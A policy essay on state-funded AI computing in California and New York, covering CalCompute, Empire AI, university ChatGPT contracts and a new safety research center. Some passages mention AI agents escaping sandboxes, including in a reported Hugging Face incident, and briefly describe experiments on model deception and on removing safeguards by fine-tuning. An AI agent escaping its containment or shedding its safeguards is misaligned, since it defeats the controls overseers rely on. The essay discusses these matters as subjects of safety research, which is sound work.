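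For the surcharge to bring section 11546.8 into operation, lawmakers would have to appropriate the proceeds as well as impose the charge, though they could do both in one bill.

### What the public colleges did meanwhile

California's public colleges have been sharing computers without CalCompute, through a network called CENIC AIR. Campuses buy their own hardware and keep it in their own data centers. CENIC, the nonprofit that connects California's schools and colleges to high-speed internet, runs the network with the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC). In March 2026, SDSC counted 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses, including those of UC, California State University and community colleges (SDSC, 2026).

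That is more than twice as many GPUs as Alpha and Beta have together. CENIC AIR is probably much weaker for training large models, because its hardware is spread across the state and a big training run needs chips that can exchange data very quickly. This matters little for many small jobs. CENIC AIR already has equipment that the colleges own and a central staff to operate it, both of which the CalCompute section calls for, so expanding it might be the fastest way for the state to get a first version of CalCompute.

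The colleges' newer plans are meant more to replace commercial chatbots than to support research. The community colleges, together the country's largest higher education system, have requested $21 million from the state for 2027-28 to develop a more independent AI network, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, and California State University described its talks with the other two systems as "initial conversations".

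Meanwhile, the universities have kept buying from OpenAI. On November 19, 2026, UC announced a systemwide agreement that will cost $1.2 million a year, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). It gives all students and faculty access to ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, over the objections of faculty who called the deal "unwise", according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reported that California State University renewed its own contract at $13 million a year for three years. The $39 million total is almost exactly what New York approved for Beta. ChatGPT serves a whole student body, but unlike Beta, it does not let a researcher train a model from scratch or examine the inner workings of an existing one.

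The price OpenAI gave UC also makes it much harder for the community colleges to promise a system at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", as their proposal does. The $21 million would cover less than two years of payments under California State's contract, but more than 17 years under UC's. The colleges may have better reasons than savings for wanting their own system, such as control over student data.

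California Community Colleges' *2027 28 Shared Advocacy Request Appendix E* requests another $10 million in one-time funding and $30 million a year for training and AI literacy, so that staff know how to use AI. That money would come from the share of state revenue that Proposition 98 guarantees to schools and community colleges. UC has no such guarantee, so a CalCompute housed there would have to compete with other state programs for money in a budget that California's next governor will negotiate.

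## Should states supply computing for safety research? The arguments and New York's 2026 testing center

A California law lists safety among CalCompute's aims, but CalCompute has no machine. New York built its machines before planning to use some of them for safety research. On November 10, 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. She said its scientists would "independently test and analyze the world's most powerful AI systems," according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

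### What New York has announced and what is running

The center will be more a network than a laboratory. More than 80 scientists will take part while staying at their home institutions, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reported that the center would "employ" about 80, but its known funding is too small to pay that many. Donors led by Tom Secunda, the chair of Empire AI's board, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million in capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment. If the center spent the whole gift on 80 researchers over five years, each would get $75,000 a year, with nothing left over. The state has also promised operating money, but the universities will probably keep paying most of these people.

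In January, SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) promised an "immediate national search" for the center's leaders. Ten months later, Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, were still interim co-directors.

Hochul spoke of launching the center "today", but Hell Gate reported that it would start by the new year. Binghamton originally planned to find a temporary site over the summer and a permanent one later, according to Pipe Dream, the university's student newspaper. The center has leaders, pledged money and a connection to working computers, but it has not yet published a test of any model.

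Some of the planned research is theoretical, such as work on the mathematical limits of AI and on formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. Other researchers will study how models work internally, how to make them behave as intended, hardware security, and AI in biology, including its risks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) also mentions tests of whether people can manipulate AI systems or use them to compromise privacy. Morrisett gave Hell Gate two specific examples. One was stopping AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, as agents did in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The other was working out how to evaluate the guardrails that companies put on their models.

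The center will also help with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires large developers of frontier models to register with the state, publish safety frameworks describing how they manage their models' risks, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Pipe Dream reported a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

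Researchers at the center will assess the frameworks, according to Hell Gate. FingerLakes1.com said the center would work with the state's AI office on request, which makes it an adviser, not a regulator. Assessing the frameworks is the center's most clearly defined job, and it needs hardly any computing. Researchers need expertise and time to read a framework, and access to the model to check that its behavior matches the framework.

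Neither SUNY's January announcement nor the November news coverage mentions a fixed share of Empire AI for the center, or an agreement with any company for access to its models. If the center has no allocation of its own, its Columbia researchers would presumably use Columbia's share of the machines, and its Binghamton researchers would compete with the rest of SUNY for computing time.

### Independence from the companies

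Hochul's case for the center is that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Secunda argues that the public will trust AI only if independent researchers can test systems and explain how they behave. Public computing helps researchers stay independent, because those who borrow a company's GPUs have a reason not to embarrass it and may lose access after publishing unfavorable findings.

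Empire AI frees researchers from depending on a company for GPUs, but a company can still control the model they test. When researchers test a closed model through its public interface, every question goes to the company's servers. The company can see the questions, limit them, change the model between rounds of tests, or close the account.

Secunda led the gift that pays for the center and chairs the board of the consortium whose machines it will use. That is a lot of influence for one person, but Bloomberg, which Secunda co-founded, is not a frontier developer. The conflict is therefore milder than the one the Future of Life Institute feared for CalCompute, where regulated companies could have become donors. The center also relies on Albany for operating money. SUNY's announcement gave special attention to AI in the public sector, and the center might find it awkward to report that a state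 agency's system is unsafe. Publishing all results, along with the rules for choosing what to test, would reduce both problems.

### Concentration and access

According to Caribbean Life, when Hochul first argued for Empire AI in 2024, she said that a few large technology companies held more and more of the computing resources and that "researchers, public interest organizations, and small companies are being left behind", with serious consequences for safety. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a more modest claim in University at Buffalo's *AI's role as public resource* (2026). He accepts that AI computing is mostly a private endeavor but argues that government should make sure academics, public organizations and civil society get some of it.

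Carson's version is easier to defend. Alpha and Beta together have 480 GPUs. In early 2024, Meta planned to acquire about 730 times as many. Buying Alpha and Beta did not noticeably change the companies' share of the world's computing, but it made a large difference to the people who can use them.

Empire AI is open to a narrower group than its advocates had in mind. A 2024 opinion piece in City & State argued that "we cannot leave that in the hands of private companies alone" and welcomed Empire AI for making research affordable to nonprofits and schools. Hochul also mentioned small companies. But only faculty at member institutions and their research groups can apply, so an independent safety nonprofit would need to partner with a professor. CalCompute's stated purposes are broader, but it does not exist yet.

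Some critics think programs like these could worsen concentration. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's effects on society, argued that the proposed National AI Research Resource would entrench the big technology companies because it would rely on their infrastructure. This criticism applies much better to commercial cloud credits than to a machine that a nonprofit owns. It still partly applies in Buffalo, where much of the public money went to Nvidia and the consortium will have to buy from Nvidia or a rival for every new generation of chips. Renting would not avoid this, since most clouds also run on Nvidia's chips, and would add the cloud company as a second supplier. A state could ask for bids from several chipmakers, but its researchers would then have to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware.

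### How far the machines are from the frontier

Venu Govindaraju, who oversees research at the University at Buffalo, concedes that universities cannot outspend the technology companies but says that with Empire AI "academia remains at the frontier" while pursuing a different mission. Hochul went further in November and said the center would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". That is wrong, because El Capitan, a federal supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 comparable processors. Govindaraju's claim depends on the meaning of "frontier", which SB 53 defines for models as having been trained by their developer with more than 10^26 operations.

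The original Alpha had 96 Nvidia H100s. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs lose time while chips wait for data and for each other, so suppose that Alpha achieves 40 percent of its rated speed:

96 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.84 × 10^16 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.84 × 10^16) ≈ 2.6 × 10^9 seconds, or about 82 years

Beta officially has 11 times that capacity, so the run would take about seven and a half years, or about three at full rated speed. Both estimates assume that the machine never breaks down and that nobody else uses it. The factor of 11 may also be too high. The consortium's own exchange rate between Alpha and Beta hours implies a factor of six, and the run would then take nearly 14 years.

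Gamma would narrow the gap but not close it. HR&A expects it to have at least five times the combined capacity of Alpha and Beta. At five times, the same run would take roughly 15 months, starting in late 2028, and Gamma could run no other projects during that time. The threshold is also only the minimum for the frontier category, and Empire AI could not build a model comparable to the companies' best on any plausible budget.

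### Which safety research fits a state machine

But a lot of safety research doesn't require building such a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or less than an hour on the original Alpha. The 2,000 service units that a new Columbia project can request would train about two dozen of these models, enough for an experiment on, say, which training data make a model deceptive or easier to manipulate.

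Models this small are too weak to show many of the abilities that worry safety researchers, and results from them may not hold for larger models. To study those abilities, it is better to use a large open-weight model that someone else has already trained. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of eight Beta GPUs. With the model on their own machine, researchers can record its internal activity, alter it and observe the effect, or fine-tune the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can also run it as an agent in a sandbox and watch for attempts to escape, which was Morrisett's first example. No company can see or stop these experiments, and another laboratory can repeat them on exactly the same model.

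Morrisett's other example fits much less well. Many of the guardrails on commercial models are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the company's servers. Outsiders can probe them through the public interface, but they would need the company's help to find out why one failed. They would also need it to study a closed model's internal workings, its training data, its versions without safeguards, or an unreleased model, and more GPUs in Buffalo would not replace that help.

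So the center will need agreements with companies, or a law that compels access, before it can do much of what Hochul promised. The RAISE Act duties that News 12 and FingerLakes1.com described require companies to hand over documents and incident reports, not models. The prospect of a public assessment might lead some companies to cooperate, but it might also lead them to write vaguer frameworks.

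### Owning, renting and the federal alternative

Opposition to the spending has mostly been local and practical. The Buffalo petitioners wanted the money spent on other things, and when Binghamton announced the center, some students replied on Instagram that the university should first improve things like campus dining, Pipe Dream reported. The students' objection was partly misplaced, because most of the center's first money was a gift for this purpose. But the general objection is fair, because GPUs are quickly outclassed, as the gap between Alpha's chips and Beta's shows. A state that buys one machine has in effect committed itself to buying another, and New York's user fees would cover only part of the price.

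An old GPU still runs a given open-weight model as well as it did when it was new, but some newer models that researchers need to study are too large for it.

A state could instead give researchers vouchers to spend with cloud companies, as the NAIRR pilot partly does. Nonprofits and startups could receive them too, and nobody would have to wait for a building like Gamma, which is running about two years late. Whether vouchers would cost more depends mainly on how busy a state-owned machine would be. Beta's equipment cost $40 million for 288 GPUs. If they are busy 90 percent of the time for five years, that comes to about $3.50 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff. At 50 percent, it is more than $6. Beta's users pay $1, so someone else covers most of the cost in either case. A state could compare these figures with a cloud company's bulk price, as long as the quote included storage.

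New York has more than 300 projects in line for Beta, so its chips are unlikely to sit idle and owning them looks sensible. A state that doesn't know its demand could find out cheaply by offering vouchers for a year or two. Renting also poses a problem for safety research, because the cloud company sets the terms of use, and research on removing a model's safeguards can look a lot like misuse. If the cloud company also develops models, or has invested in a developer, renting brings back the conflict of interest that public computing is supposed to remove.

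Another objection is that the federal government already supplies computing for research. The NAIRR pilot has capacity equal to roughly 5,000 H100s. Alpha and Beta together equal between 770 and 1,250, depending on which figure for Beta is right, so researchers at New York's member institutions have 15 to 25 percent as much computing as the pilot offers the entire country. For them, Empire AI clearly does more than duplicate the pilot. Nationally, it is an odd way to distribute computing, because a good safety researcher in Ohio gets none of it. A larger federal pool would be fairer and probably more efficient, but a state legislature can't create one.

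### Speeding up capabilities as well as safety

Most research on a general-purpose machine has nothing to do with making AI safer, and some of it may make AI more powerful. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2022 that researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk should look for work that improves safety relative to general capabilities, since work that improves both may leave the world no safer. They were not writing about state computing, but by their standard Empire AI does not obviously qualify as a safety program. Hochul's hopes for it in 2024 included "new companies and products", and none of HR&A's three categories of projects on Alpha was safety.

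A university cluster with a few hundred GPUs can't push the frontier forward through training runs when companies have hundreds of thousands, but it could produce ideas that help companies do so. In 2022 Stanford researchers developed FlashAttention, a way to do one of the central calculations in a language model faster and with less memory, and companies went on to use it in training much larger models.

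Still, the added risk is probably small. Companies employ many people to look for this kind of improvement, so a university would often make a discovery only somewhat sooner than a company would have. Much of the work on Empire AI also applies AI to medicine or climate science, which does little to advance the models themselves. The stronger worry is about how computing time is divided between safety research and other work. Safety researchers outside the companies have few other sources of computing, so each hour is worth more to them than to the companies, but they benefit only if they are given the time.

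### A reserved share

Neither state guarantees safety researchers any computing. Empire AI divides its service units among institutions, and each sets its own priorities. Rochester's priorities favored projects with outside grants, not safety research. The first draft of CalCompute's legislation put safety research first, but the version now in law does not.

General access has advantages over a reserved share. Nobody has to decide what counts as safety research, and a professor of medicine who finds that a diagnostic model fails on some patients doesn't have to apply under a special heading. Reserving a share also encourages applicants to relabel their projects and can leave GPUs idle while other researchers wait.

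The center's kind of work, however, is time-sensitive. A warning about flaws in a new open-weight model is most useful in the first few weeks after release, before many people have built products on the model. A researcher who has to wait for the next annual call for proposals will miss that period.

Reserving a tenth of Empire AI's annual service units would give the center 630,000 units, enough to run 36 Beta GPUs all year, or four copies of a trillion-parameter model with a few GPUs to spare. This would cost $315,000 a year at the normal price, or $630,000 at the priority queue's double rate, which is about 2 percent of the gift from Secunda and the other donors. Jobs from the consortium's free queue could use any GPUs the center left idle.

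The main obstacle is therefore political rather than financial, since every institution with an allocation would have to give up a tenth of it to a center run by officials from Cornell and Columbia. This would be easier to accept if an independent panel awarded the time project by project and let safety researchers outside the center apply. California would have no existing users to persuade. If the Legislature ever funds the CalCompute consortium, the consortium's framework must include a process for choosing users and projects, and the consortium could recommend reserving a share for safety research before anyone has a claim on the machine.
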